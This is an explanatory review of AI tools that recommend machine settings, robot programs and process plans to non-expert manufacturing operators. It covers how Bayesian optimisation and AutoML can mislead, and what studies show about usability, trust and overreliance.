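# AI configuration tools for non-expert operators in manufacturing: usability, trust and overreliance

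## What are AI configuration tools, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI configuration tool is software that chooses or proposes settings, programs, models or procedures for a production process. A 3D printer needs a speed and an acceleration, a milling machine needs a cutter and a depth of cut, and an assembly robot needs a path and a limit on how hard it may push. Traditionally a specialist worked these out, or an operator found them by trial and error. A configuration tool calculates a recommendation, which a person can accept, change or reject.

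Recommendations often go to non-expert operators, who run or set up production and may know the process very well but have no training in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). Someone with twenty years on the same press may be better than anyone else in the building at judging whether a pressure setting is sensible, yet have no way to tell whether the training data for the model behind a recommendation included a similar case.

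### The kinds of tool

The simplest AI configuration tools recommend machine settings. *A Collaborative Process Parameter Recommender System for Fleets of Networked Manufacturing Machines* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one used to choose speed and acceleration for ten 3D printers, to improve print quality and productivity. Printers of the same make and model behave differently, and the differences grow as they wear. Tuning each one by trial and error is impractical in a plant with hundreds of printers, so operators run them all on the same settings, which suit some machines badly. The software predicts how untried settings will perform on one printer partly from results on the others. It found good settings faster than a version that did not share data between printers.

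An operator may see a screen like the prototype in Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer's *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0* (2023). A table has three columns: the default settings for the process step, the settings an AI model suggests for the chosen batch of material, and the operator's own values, within limits. The measurements the model predicts for the finished part under each option appear beside the settings. The operator presses "Go" for the option they want to use.

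Robot-program optimisers adjust the numbers in an existing program. Alt, Zahn and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics*, tried one on a robot that assembles the gearbox of a small electric motor. The robot picks up a gear, searches in a spiral for the axle and pushes the gear on. The user selects data from earlier runs, trains a model of the robot's behaviour on them, and picks goals such as a shorter cycle or a limit on force. A "Guided" mode hides most of the technical controls from people new to AI. More recent tools also write the program. In *RoboCritics* (2026), the user describes a task in a chat window and a language model drafts the robot program. The tool then automatically checks collisions, pinch points, joint speed and two other properties, and the user can replay a simulation before the real robot moves.

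Process planners choose the steps of production and their order. *User Centered Design and Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence based Process Recommender* (Brillowski, Gries and colleagues, 2022) compares an Excel planning sheet with two AI designs for planning the production of textile-reinforced composite parts. The Optimisation App builds the whole process chain by itself and gives the planner few ways to overrule it. The Recommender App proposes a technology for each step, shows the quality of each proposal with a traffic-light indicator, and leaves the decision to the planner.

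Planners have improved a lot since then. *MillBill* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a 3D design, plans the milling with a language model and produces the machine code. In simulated milling of 100 parts, the agent left 97.4% of the target surface within 0.1 mm of the design, against 94.3% for the best rival agent, which wrote its own toolpath code with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the gain came from the conventional geometry software around the language model. That software reached 97.0% without the language model. The paper notes that process planning in practice still relies on human experts.

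AutoML is software that automates the choice, training and tuning of machine-learning models, and no-code products let users do this work through buttons and menus. Visual inspection is an obvious use. An operator photographs good and scratched housings and labels the pictures, and the software trains a model that sorts parts on the line. Here the tool's recommendation is a whole model, so a labelling mistake can affect every part that passes the camera. *Digital Assistance Systems to Implement Machine Learning in Manufacturing* (Rosemeyer, Pinzone and Metternich, 2024) reviewed 29 papers on software that helps manufacturing staff build machine-learning applications. Only two concerned machine vision; monitoring of production, power consumption and wear was more common. The papers concentrated on the technology and did much less to involve users or validate the software in real plants.

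Language-model assistants take questions and requests in plain language. According to IndustryWeek's *Making Generative AI Work for Everyone in a Factory Setting*, they appeal because industrial software used to require special training, in query languages for engineers and layers of menus for operators. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) reports a very small test of an assistant loaded with equipment manuals from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Three people with equipment experience rated its answers to six prompts on how to use machines, troubleshooting, and safety and specifications. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes a language model that reads and writes the variables in a machine's controller. If this model misread a request to change a value, it could set the machine wrongly, which is a more direct consequence than giving the operator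 a bad answer.

### Who uses them, and why firms want operators to

Mendoza and colleagues defined three user roles based on discussions with their industrial partners. The machine operator works on one process step, has little time, and needs to catch obvious mistakes in the model's proposals. The field expert, or process expert, understands the process in depth and needs to check what the model has learned, including for smaller inaccuracies. The AI expert needs to find out why a prediction was wrong to fix the model. Mendoza and colleagues describe these roles as a chain in which the AI expert builds the model, the field expert verifies its output, and the operator uses it only if it deserves trust.

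Rosemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that many companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, lack data scientists, the first link in that chain, but usually have plenty of manufacturing knowledge. Firms therefore want software that lets the people who know the process do the machine learning too. They also want to cut costs. Alt and colleagues describe tuning robot programs during the start-up of a new cell as a major expense in automation. Shop-floor staff already do a good deal of configuration. Mayr-Dorn, Winterer and colleagues note in *Assessing industrial end-user programming of robotic production cells* that non-programmers typically adapt the robots there, often with visual programming languages. But a firm without an AI expert also lacks the person who would notice a fault in the model itself. Some of that checking then falls to the operator, whose job in the three-role scheme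 is only to catch obvious blunders.

Companies have announced large deployments in 2026. Rockwell Automation (2026), which makes factory automation equipment, says that its Singapore plant uses more than 50 digital and AI-enabled tools, and credits them with more efficient output, fewer defects and faster onboarding of new workers. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), an article on Microsoft's own news site, describes one of these tools, an assistant for technicians trained on machine manuals, data from the plant's manufacturing software and workers' expert knowledge. Before the plant had the assistant, a technician with a stalled machine might leaf through hundreds of pages to find an error code and the recommended fix.

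The numbers are larger at GE Appliances, which runs more than 800 AI agents in manufacturing, logistics and supply chain, according to what it told Moore (2026) in *GE Appliances Expands Factory AI With 800 Gemini Enterprise Agents*. The company says its Google platform also lets employees create low-code and no-code tools, and that agents analyse a shift's data in minutes instead of hours. Most of the factory uses it names are summaries, monitoring and questions about production data, which are quite different from choosing a machine's settings. These are the companies' own claims, and neither Rockwell's announcement nor Moore's report gives figures for how often the tools are wrong or how often employees act on a wrong answer.

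### Trust and reliance

Those missing figures concern reliance, which is easy to confuse with trust. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following the system's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on people making decisions with AI advice and found that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice at the right moments. A person can trust a tool without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator who is behind on the shift's target may distrust the tool but press "Go" anyway because working out another setting takes too long. A colleague may trust the tool but keep using yesterday's values.

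Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is in the case at hand, not just on average. Suppose a settings recommender is right nine times in ten overall, but nearly all its errors involve one new grade of plastic. An operator who trusts it 90% on every job trusts it too little on the familiar plastic and too much on the new grade. A well-calibrated operator would accept most recommendations for the familiar plastic and check every one for the new grade.

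An example shows why it matters how researchers count. A tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. An operator follows 85 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

- Agreement, the share of all recommendations followed, is (85 + 6) / 100 = 91%.
- Underreliance, the share of right recommendations rejected, is 5 / 90, or about 6%.
- Overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations followed, is 6 / 10 = 60%.

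On the agreement figure alone, this looks like an operator whose behaviour matches a tool that is right 90% of the time. In fact more than half of the tool's errors get through. Very different operators can produce the same 91%:

| Operator | Right ones followed (of 90) | Wrong ones followed (of 10) | Agreement | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 85 | 6 | 91% | 6% | 60% |
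| A careful checker | 90 | 1 | 91% | 0% | 10% |
| Someone who never spots an error | 81 | 10 | 91% | 10% | 100% |

If a tool is right a fraction *r* of the time, and an operator rejects a fraction *u* of its correct recommendations (underreliance) and accepts a fraction *o* of its wrong ones (overreliance), then agreement = *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*o*. The weight on *o* shrinks as the tool becomes more accurate. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the agreement rates of an operator who catches every error and one who catches none differ by one percentage point, other things being equal.

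Counting correct decisions does not solve the problem. The operator in the example makes 89 correct decisions by accepting 85 good recommendations and rejecting 4 bad ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would make 90, but would also accept all ten bad ones. Which operator a factory should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a good setting may waste twenty minutes, whereas accepting a bad one may break a spindle. After rejecting a recommendation, the operator also still has to find a setting that works.

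Overreliance is also hard to measure from only a few wrong recommendations. If participants accept 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 83%. An experiment needs many deliberate errors, or many participants, to estimate overreliance precisely.

Studies differ in how they measure reliance. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance, and 8 reported agreement with the AI, which doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Most of the experiments also asked for the participant's own answer before showing the AI's, so researchers could see how often people who were initially wrong switched to good advice and how often people who were initially right rejected bad advice. An operator using a screen like Mendoza and colleagues' gives no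 first answer, so the log doesn't show whether they picked the AI's column after consideration or out of habit.

### What the questionnaires measure

Much of the evidence on these tools comes from questionnaires that people fill in after using them. On the System Usability Scale, users rate ten statements about how easy a system is to use. Their ratings are converted to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Brillowski and colleagues cite cut-offs from earlier research: below 50 is unacceptable, above 73 is good and above 85 is excellent. In their own study, the Recommender App scored 91.4, the Optimisation App 80.2 and the Excel tool 48.5.

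The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload by having people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often use only part of it. Alt and colleagues used five of its questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so their results are not directly comparable with full NASA-TLX scores. The performance scale measures how well people think they did, which may differ from how well they actually did.

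In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system, for example about its reliability. Brillowski and colleagues used one by the psychologist Moritz Körber, with answers from 1 to 6. Their 17 participants knew composites well but had little experience of process planning, and most held a degree. They gave the Optimisation App an average trust score of 4.67, close to the Recommender App's 4.94. The Optimisation App scored well on both trust and usability, yet 9 of the 17 participants used it to produce a process chain that was technically infeasible or had the wrong degree of automation. Often they had entered the right inputs but never pressed "optimise" or checked the result. Those cases are not strictly overreliance on a wrong recommendation, because the optimiser had not run.

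## How does a tool arrive at a recommendation, and where does it go wrong?

A tool that works as designed can still recommend a bad setting, for reasons that depend on how it calculates. Bayesian optimisation is a common method for choosing machine settings.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each trial costs time or material. It needs no equations for the process, only a way to change the settings and measure the result. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review 110 studies that used it on real hardware. The search goes round a loop:

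1. Run a few trials and record the settings and the result, for example the defect rate. Stenger and colleagues suggest as many trials as there are settings to tune, plus about four, so six trials for two settings.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a learned stand-in for the real process. For any untried setting it gives a predicted result (the mean) and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is (the standard deviation).
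3. Score the possible settings with a rule that uses both numbers, and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Run that trial, add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget for trials runs out.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. If the model is right, the true result should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of its predicted mean 95% of the time.

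The most common scoring rule is expected improvement. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one trial remains, and afterwards the operator must run the best setting tested so far. If the new trial beats the present best, the gain is the difference between them. If it does not, the gain is zero, because the operator keeps the old setting. Expected improvement is the average gain over all the results that the surrogate treats as possible. For something to be minimised, such as a defect rate, the formula is

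EI = (*b* − *m*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*), with *z* = (*b* − *m*)/*s*

where

- *b* is the best result so far,
- *m* is the surrogate's predicted mean for the setting under consideration,
- *s* is the standard deviation of that prediction,
- *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction beats the best so far (negative if it is worse),
- Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z*, which here is the probability that the setting beats *b*,
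- φ(*z*) is the height of that curve at *z*.

A setting scores well if its predicted result is good or very uncertain. Engineers use "exploitation" to mean trying promising settings and "exploration" to mean trying uncertain ones.

Suppose the best defect rate so far is 4.0%, and the tool compares two untried settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defect rate, *m* | 3.8% | 4.2% |
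| Standard deviation, *s* | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% range | 3.6% to 4.0% | 2.2% to 6.2% |
| *z* | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Chance of beating 4.0% | 98% | 42% |
| Expected improvement | 0.2 × 0.977 + 0.1 × 0.054 ≈ 0.20 | −0.2 × 0.421 + 1.0 × 0.391 ≈ 0.31 |

The tool proposes B, even though it predicts that B will do worse than the present best of 4.0%. A would almost certainly improve on that figure, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. B probably won't beat it, but if it does, the improvement will average 0.7 points. Testing B would also provide more new information, because the surrogate has little data on similar settings, whereas testing A would mostly confirm what the surrogate already predicts.

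### Next trial or best setting?

An operator who mistakes B for the tool's best guess and enters it for the whole night's order runs about a one-in-five chance that more than 5% of the parts will be defective. Expected improvement does not account for that risk, because it counts any defect rate above 4.0% as zero gain, whether it is 4.1% or 9%. This is reasonable for a test run of a few dozen parts, which the operator can scrap, but not for an order of 20,000.

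When the search ends, the tool needs a different calculation to choose the final setting. Frazier says it can choose either the tested setting with the best result or the setting with the best predicted mean, which may be untested. Stenger and colleagues recommend the tested setting with the best predicted mean. So in the example a screen could reasonably show B (the next trial), A (the best prediction) or the old 4.0% setting (the best one tested), and the operator can't tell which from a column headed "AI suggestion".

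In *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024) developed a way to show how much each parameter in a proposal serves exploration or exploitation. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) report that experts are still often unsure which parameters the search has already tuned well enough, and that real systems often have more than 25 parameters.

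The "best so far" may be a lucky result that nobody can repeat on the shop floor. Eight defects in a trial of 200 parts is a defect rate of 4.0%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) point out in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* that the simple formula assumes exact measurements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, compare three definitions of *b* for noisy measurements: the lowest measured result, the lowest predicted mean among tested settings, and the lowest predicted mean anywhere. They proved that for both definitions based on predictions, the average shortfall per trial shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate. They could prove only a weaker guarantee for the lowest measured result.

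### When the model or the goal is wrong

The uncertainty *s* is also an estimate. It depends on how quickly results change as the settings change, which the surrogate estimates from the same few trials. Stenger and colleagues warn that a standard way of doing this can do poorly early in a search. If the surrogate models the process as smoother than it is, the ranges it reports are too narrow.

Bayesian optimisation tests its proposals on the machine, so a bad prediction is soon corrected by a real result. Other tools fit a model to old production data and search the model without running new trials. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes the main difficulty, which is that the data may barely cover the region with the best results, and the search can extrapolate into areas where the model is unreliable. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu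 and colleagues (2025) call it "objective hacking" when an optimiser exploits the model's errors in those areas and reports misleadingly good performance.

The defect rate displayed for a recommended setting can be too low even if the model has no bias, because choosing the lowest prediction favors settings whose defects the model underestimates. Suppose 100 untried settings would all really give 4.0% defects, and the model's predictions are typically off by half a percentage point in either direction, independently for each setting. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 2.7% on average, so the tool will display about 2.7% for a setting that produces 4.0%. The effect is worse where the model has little data, because its errors are larger there.

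A search can also succeed at the wrong goal. Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, tuned two controller settings on a real motor drive, using a variant of the method suited to whole-number settings. The two settings determine how closely the current in the motor follows its target. After 30 trials, which took a few minutes, the chosen setting had about 30% less tracking error than the values that experienced technicians had picked. But it overshot the target by 4.5% of the step, against 2.1% for the technicians' values. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the motor drives. (Random trials achieved the same tracking error after 30 attempts, though with more overshoot.)

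The software gave equal weight to four measures of performance, and running the search for longer did not improve all of them. Between 30 and 100 trials, the tracking error of the chosen setting rose by about 8% while its overshoot fell, because the equal weights favoured a different compromise when there were more candidates. Users can select "balanced", "fast" or "smooth" weights, although these made only a modest difference here. They can also set upper limits on overshoot and oscillation. If no candidate meets those limits, the software chooses from the full list, so it can return a setting that breaks a limit the user typed in, and an operator would need a clear on-screen warning to know this had happened.

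Petrovic and colleagues ran all their trials without a load on the motor, and name this as a key limitation. Results from any search hold for the conditions in which the trials took place. Those conditions change, or drift, as cutters wear, a new batch of plastic arrives or the hall gets warmer in summer. In the standard surrogate, uncertainty depends on how far a setting is from the tested ones, not on how old the tests are. A setting tested in January keeps its narrow uncertainty range in July, even if the machine has worn since. Some versions of Bayesian optimisation are designed for changing conditions, but an operator can't tell from a recommendation which version produced it.

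### Shadow Program Inversion

The gearbox-assembly tool described earlier uses Shadow Program Inversion, a method that Alt, Katic and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robot Program Parameter Inference via Differentiable Shadow Program Inversion*. It applies to robot programs built from ready-made skills, such as approaching a part or searching in a spiral for a hole. Each skill has parameters such as speed, acceleration and pushing force. Software can optimise these much faster if it can calculate whether a small increase in each one would make the result better or worse, but ordinary robot skills don't allow that calculation. The method therefore trains a copy of the program, the "shadow", which contains neural networks and does allow it. The shadow predicts the robot's path, the forces and the chance of success from a set of parameters.

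The optimiser starts from a set of parameters, predicts the outcome, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that improves the predicted score, and repeats this a few hundred times without moving the robot. The software then copies the final values into the original program. On a task of finding holes in a circuit board, with 50,000 simulated and 2,500 real runs as training data, the optimised values nearly eliminated the failures that remained with a human expert's values. But the mathematical argument that the method finds near-optimal values holds only if, among other things, the shadow is a faithful copy of the real program. Whether it is depends largely on what the user does. In their 2024 study, Alt and colleagues divide the user's work into three steps and describe the difficulties novices have with each.

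The user starts by choosing data from earlier runs. Novices generally miss that the data must cover the whole range the optimiser will search, with enough variation. A stable production cell is a poor source of such data. If every run for six months used an insertion speed of 20 mm/s, the data contain nothing about 30 mm/s, and any prediction for that speed is extrapolation. In *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation*, Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deliberately varying positions, speeds and force limits while a robot plugged in each of five car connectors about 4,000 times. Varying the settings this way makes a cell less efficient while it lasts.

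Next the user trains the shadow and has to judge whether it is good enough. Kienle and colleagues trained shadows on different amounts of data and used each one to optimise the same program, which initially succeeded 93% of the time and took 12.6 seconds.

| Training runs | Score for predicting success (F1, out of 100) | Average error in predicted motion length (data points) | Success after optimisation | Time after optimisation |
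|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.4 | 1,159 | 80% | 13.4 s |
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 48 | 95% | 9.2 s |
| 2,000 | 96.2 | 52 | 98% | 8.6 s |
| 4,000 | 98.4 | 38 | 98% | 9.0 s |

With 200 runs, optimisation made the program slower and nearly tripled its failures. A novice who looked only at the F1 score would still have rated the model trained on those runs joint best. F1 combines how many real successes a model finds with how many of its predicted successes are real. It was a poor guide here because 93 of the 100 test runs succeeded, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 96.4. The model's error showed in its prediction of the motion's length, which was off by the equivalent of nearly a minute. Collecting 1,000 runs took about three hours, so someone under time pressure might stop at 200.

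Finally, the user chooses the goals, and the software combines them into one score. Suppose one set of parameters takes 9 seconds and fails 2% of the time, and another takes 7 seconds and fails 10% of the time. The faster set scores better only if the software treats saving one second as worth more than four extra percentage points of failures. The right weighting depends on what a failed insertion costs in that plant. In the "Guided" mode for people new to AI, users can only switch goals on or off, and the software assigns default weights. This prevents some mistakes, but the resulting program relies on someone else's view of what a failure costs.

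An unsuitable goal can completely change the robot's behaviour. In 2021, Alt and colleagues optimised the circuit-board search only for a short path and got what they call a "fail fast" policy, because a search that stops early has a short path whether or not it finds the hole.

### Misleading accuracy and missing requirements

AutoML typically trains many models on some of the data, tests them on the rest and reports the accuracy of the best. That figure can be far too high. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) lists data leakage and inadequate validation among the recurring problems in machine-learning work. It adds that a visual no-code tool makes the order of the steps easier to see but may still let the user choose an unsuitable test.

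Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that should be reserved for testing, or that will not be available when the model is in use. Suppose an operator takes five photos of each of 200 housings, and the software sets aside a random fifth of the photos for testing. More than 99% of the test photos will then have at least one photo of the same housing in the training data. The model can score well by recognising individual housings, which will not help it assess new ones. The software should instead have put all photos of the same housing in either the training set or the test set.

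The share of defective parts can also differ between the test set and the production line. A model that catches 95% of scratched housings and passes 95% of good ones has an accuracy of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 1% of housings in production are scratched, then out of 10,000 the model correctly rejects 95 scratched ones, misses 5 and wrongly rejects 495 good ones. Its accuracy is still 95%, but 84% of the parts it rejects are good.

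Other differences are harder to predict. Control Engineering's *Trust and reliability are crucial for AI in industrial applications* repeats a vendor's account, given at a 2022 conference, of an inspection model that worked on one line but did badly on another that engineers thought was identical. The operator on the new line was six inches taller and blocked more of the background light. In another case, a pen lay on the table in every training image, and the AI used it as a reference point. More varied training data can help. Kienle and colleagues collected theirs over several days and found in 2025 that their system worked well under changing lighting, although they list performance outside the training conditions as something to improve.

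Language models can leave necessary requirements out of the procedures they draft. A model works from the request, its training data and any documents it can access, and if none of these mentions a requirement, nothing makes the model include it. For example, a technician who asks for a quick way to change a mould may get ten clear, correct steps that omit the plant's own rule that the mould must cool below a certain temperature before anyone lifts it. Checking the steps for mistakes won't reveal the omission, so the reader has to remember the rule. Automatic checks have a similar limit. RoboCritics checks a robot program for five properties and will not detect a missing requirement of any other kind. Numerical optimisers can also fail this way, since an optimiser that isn't given a force limit may recommend too much force.

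### What the operator would see

Operators see only the screen and the parts that come off the machine, and have to infer the rest. Leakage and omission are especially hard to notice before production starts, because leakage inflates the accuracy figure and an omission leaves a draft that looks complete.

| Source of error | How it arises | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Trial mistaken for best setting | The tool proposes an uncertain setting in the hope of a large gain | An unfamiliar setting, perhaps with a worse predicted result than today's |
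| Lucky trial | Too few parts measured | A "best" result that nobody can repeat |
| Extrapolation | The search moves outside the data | A prediction better than anything the machine has achieved, often with unusual settings |
| Poorly trained model | Too few runs, or unsuitable ones | A good accuracy score, then a slower or less reliable program |
| Wrong objective | Goals missing or badly weighted | The displayed figure improves while something else gets worse, such as overshoot or failed insertions |
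| Data leakage | The same parts in training and test data | Near-perfect test accuracy, then poor results on new parts |
| Unrepresentative test parts | Different light, defects or proportions on the line | A model that works in the trial, then misses defects or fills the reject bin with good parts |
| Omission | Neither the request nor the documents mention a requirement | A procedure that looks complete |
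| Drift | Wear, new material or a change in temperature | The same settings and the same stated certainty, but gradually worse parts |

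## Can operators without machine-learning training use these tools correctly?

In studies of these tools, most people finish the task and say the tool was easy to use. Few studies checked whether the results were right, and in the most relevant one that did, more than half of the plans people made with a well-rated tool were faulty. Even when a tool calculates perfectly, the result can be bad if the user gives it the wrong task or never runs it.

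### Three tools for the same planning job

Brillowski and colleagues had 17 people plan the production of composite parts with the three tools introduced earlier: the step-by-step Recommender App, the automatic Optimisation App and the Excel tool. Each person did four tasks of increasing difficulty with each tool, using the tools in random order. On a scale from 1 to 6, the participants rated their knowledge of composites at 4.5 on average, but their experience of process planning at 2.1 and of decision-support software at 1.7. In that respect, they resemble operators who know the material but are new to the tool.

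The researchers timed the planning. They also checked whether the finished plans were technically feasible and had the right degree of automation, which few other studies of these tools have done.

| | Recommender App | Optimisation App | Excel tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 91.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Trust (1 to 6) | 4.94 | 4.67 | 3.80 |
| Intention to use (1 to 6) | 5.49 | 4.73 | 3.37 |
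| Average planning time | 2 min 12 s | 1 min 36 s | 9 min 41 s |
| Faulty plans | 0 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The Optimisation App had a "good" usability score, but nine of its 17 plans were faulty. The other two tools, including the one people liked least, also produced 17 plans each, and none were faulty. With so few plans, the true share of faulty ones could be from about 31% to 74% for the Optimisation App and as high as 18% for each of the others. But the same people used all three tools, and if each person made one plan per tool, chance alone would produce a nine-to-nil split less than once in 200 times.

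The mistakes came from how people used the app. Often they had not pressed "optimise" or checked the result, even though the task description was clear. Brillowski and colleagues call this a "loss of activation" error, a psychologist's term for forgetting part of what one set out to do. They don't say how many of the nine cases it explains, but a better algorithm would not have helped in those cases. The app could have prevented the mistake by accepting only plans it had optimised.

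The other two tools made this mistake less likely. In the Excel tool, the planner has to supply the technologies and the schedule, which is slow but leaves no automatic step to forget. In the Recommender App, the planner makes a decision at each step and so at least looks at every part of the plan. Twelve of the 17 participants produced identical plans with it. Hardly any plans matched with the other tools, which is odd for an optimiser, since it should normally return the same plan for the same inputs. Some of the eight acceptable plans may therefore also have come from different inputs or from skipping the optimisation.

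The Optimisation App looks slower once its faulty plans are counted. Seventeen plans at 96 seconds each took about 27 minutes, and eight were usable, so each usable plan took roughly 3 minutes 24 seconds. The Recommender App needed 2 minutes 12 seconds. The Optimisation App may also have seemed faster partly because people skipped a step.

Brillowski and colleagues blame the missed checks partly on too much trust. One participant said of the app, "I don't even have to think for myself, it's just optimised." Their explanation is plausible, but the trust scores are not enough to confirm it. People trusted the Recommender App slightly more than the optimiser, yet made no faulty plans with it. The study also does not report whether the nine people with faulty plans trusted the optimiser more than the other eight. How much of the decision each app left to the planner seems to explain the faulty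 plans better than trust does.

The usability score was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the scale measures how easy a system felt to use, and someone who forgets a button without noticing can still find the system easy. Planning software has changed since 2022. MillBill, for example, is an agent that starts work as soon as it receives a design, so there is no "optimise" button to forget, but somebody still has to check the plan.

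### Guided and expert modes

Developers can also try to prevent mistakes by hiding controls that a beginner might get wrong. The robot-program optimiser that Alt and colleagues tested in 2024 has a Guided mode and an Expert mode, and users can switch at any time. Someone training a model in Guided mode sees only two settings, the training time and the learning rate (how strongly each round of training changes the model), and the software sets the rest. It also shows whether each robot parameter varied enough in the user's data to be worth optimising, and labels the trained model with a verdict such as "good performance" or "overfitting" (fitting the training data too closely to work well on new data).

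Twelve people used the software to optimise the gearbox-assembly program, with only a short task description to help them. All were men who had a degree and knew robotics, and eight were new to AI. The study measured "success" by the participants' own ratings, from 1 to 5, and does not report whether their programs ran faster or failed less often.

The AI novices felt as successful as the AI experts at choosing the data, but less successful at training the model and optimising the program. The equal ratings for choosing data could mean that the software's messages helped, or that the novices did not notice what they had missed, since novices tend to overlook gaps in their data. The novices also reported more time pressure and more stress or insecurity than the experts, and most people in both groups found the task mentally demanding.

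Only one participant changed mode during the test, out of curiosity. Alt and colleagues conclude that people can judge their own level of experience, but perhaps the other participants never thought about switching. Both groups said they seldom felt restricted (an average of 1.75 out of 5), but this is also weak evidence for the Guided mode, because people are unlikely to miss a setting if they don't know what it does.

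Alt and colleagues planned a much larger study that would have answered some of these questions. About 120 people would each have used one of four versions of the interface, combining high or low explanation with high or low control, while the software recorded their completion times and success rates. The study does not seem to have been published. The 2025 papers listed on the University of Bremen's *Dr. Benjamin Alt* page include work on robot optimisation, connector assembly and answering questions about design files. The planned study would have recruited students, doctoral candidates and engineers, so it would have shown only whether hiding controls helps people with technical training.

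Operators may not want adjustable settings. *Empowering Manufacturers with Privacy-Preserving AI Tools* (2025) describes software that measures the sizes of crystals in camera images. After manufacturers tried it, the developers moved the adjustable parameters behind a toggle at the bottom of the page, because operators would rarely, if ever, use them. This simplifies the page for everyday work, but when a default is wrong, the operator has to know that the toggle exists and which value to change.

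Brillowski and colleagues instead suggest adding the Excel tool's detailed cost analysis to the Recommender App as an expert mode, and having the optimiser propose alternatives after the planner has built a process chain. A planner who forgot to run the optimiser would then still have a workable plan.

### Building a model without code

AutoML makes this question more important because it lets people build a model without knowing how to test one. In *Fits and Starts* (2021), a set of interviews about AutoML in companies, one participant feared that it would "allow people to make stupid mistakes easier". The interviewees worried especially about domain experts with no formal training in data science, statistics or computer science, which describes most operators. They also thought a quick, rough model could help by revealing problems with the data early.

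Some users have trouble before they can make a methodological mistake. *Successfully Improving the User Experience of an Artificial Intelligence System* (Zender, Humm and Holzheuser, 2024) describes two rounds of tests on OMA-ML, a platform that runs several AutoML programs. The first round, with eight participants, found 104 usability problems. Most were serious, and typically participants did not know what to do on a page or with an element on it. The terminology confused AI experts as well as business users. For example, "training" usually means fitting one model, but on this platform it meant managing several AutoML programs at once.

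The developers added a walkthrough, pop-up definitions and a searchable help page, then tested the platform on 29 new people. This round found 120 problems, of which 78 were minor or less and 42 were major or worse. Some users got stuck in the walkthrough. The total isn't directly comparable with the earlier round's, because more testers find more problems. Zender and colleagues looked for obstacles in the interface and do not report whether people ended up with good models.

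A language model can remove some of these obstacles by letting users describe what they want in ordinary words. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) gave 15 people two tasks, sorting images and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Each person did both tasks once through a chat interface and once by writing code with an AutoML library. The chat interface used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, which were already old by 2025, so a version with newer models should do better.

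| | Chat interface | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the image task | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Finished the text task | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time, image task | 8.5 min | 17.3 min |
| Average time, text task | 7.2 min | 15.8 min |

The time savings are large. Completion differed by three people on one task and five on the other, which could be chance. More importantly, the comparison has little relevance to operators. Eleven of the 15 participants already knew the programming language Python, at least five worked as AI engineers or data scientists, and few operators would otherwise write code. The researchers also supplied labeled data, so participants could not have photographed the wrong parts or mislabeled a scratch.

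The accuracy results need more caution. Yao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.34% with the chat interface and 69.85% with code. But they also give 93.34% as the share of participants who were more accurate with the chat interface, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. They write that the interface eliminated syntax errors, but one of their tables lists 2.1 syntax errors per session. The model for the text task had also already been trained on the public dataset from which they took the test texts. If its training data included those same texts, the reported accuracy is too high because of data leakage.

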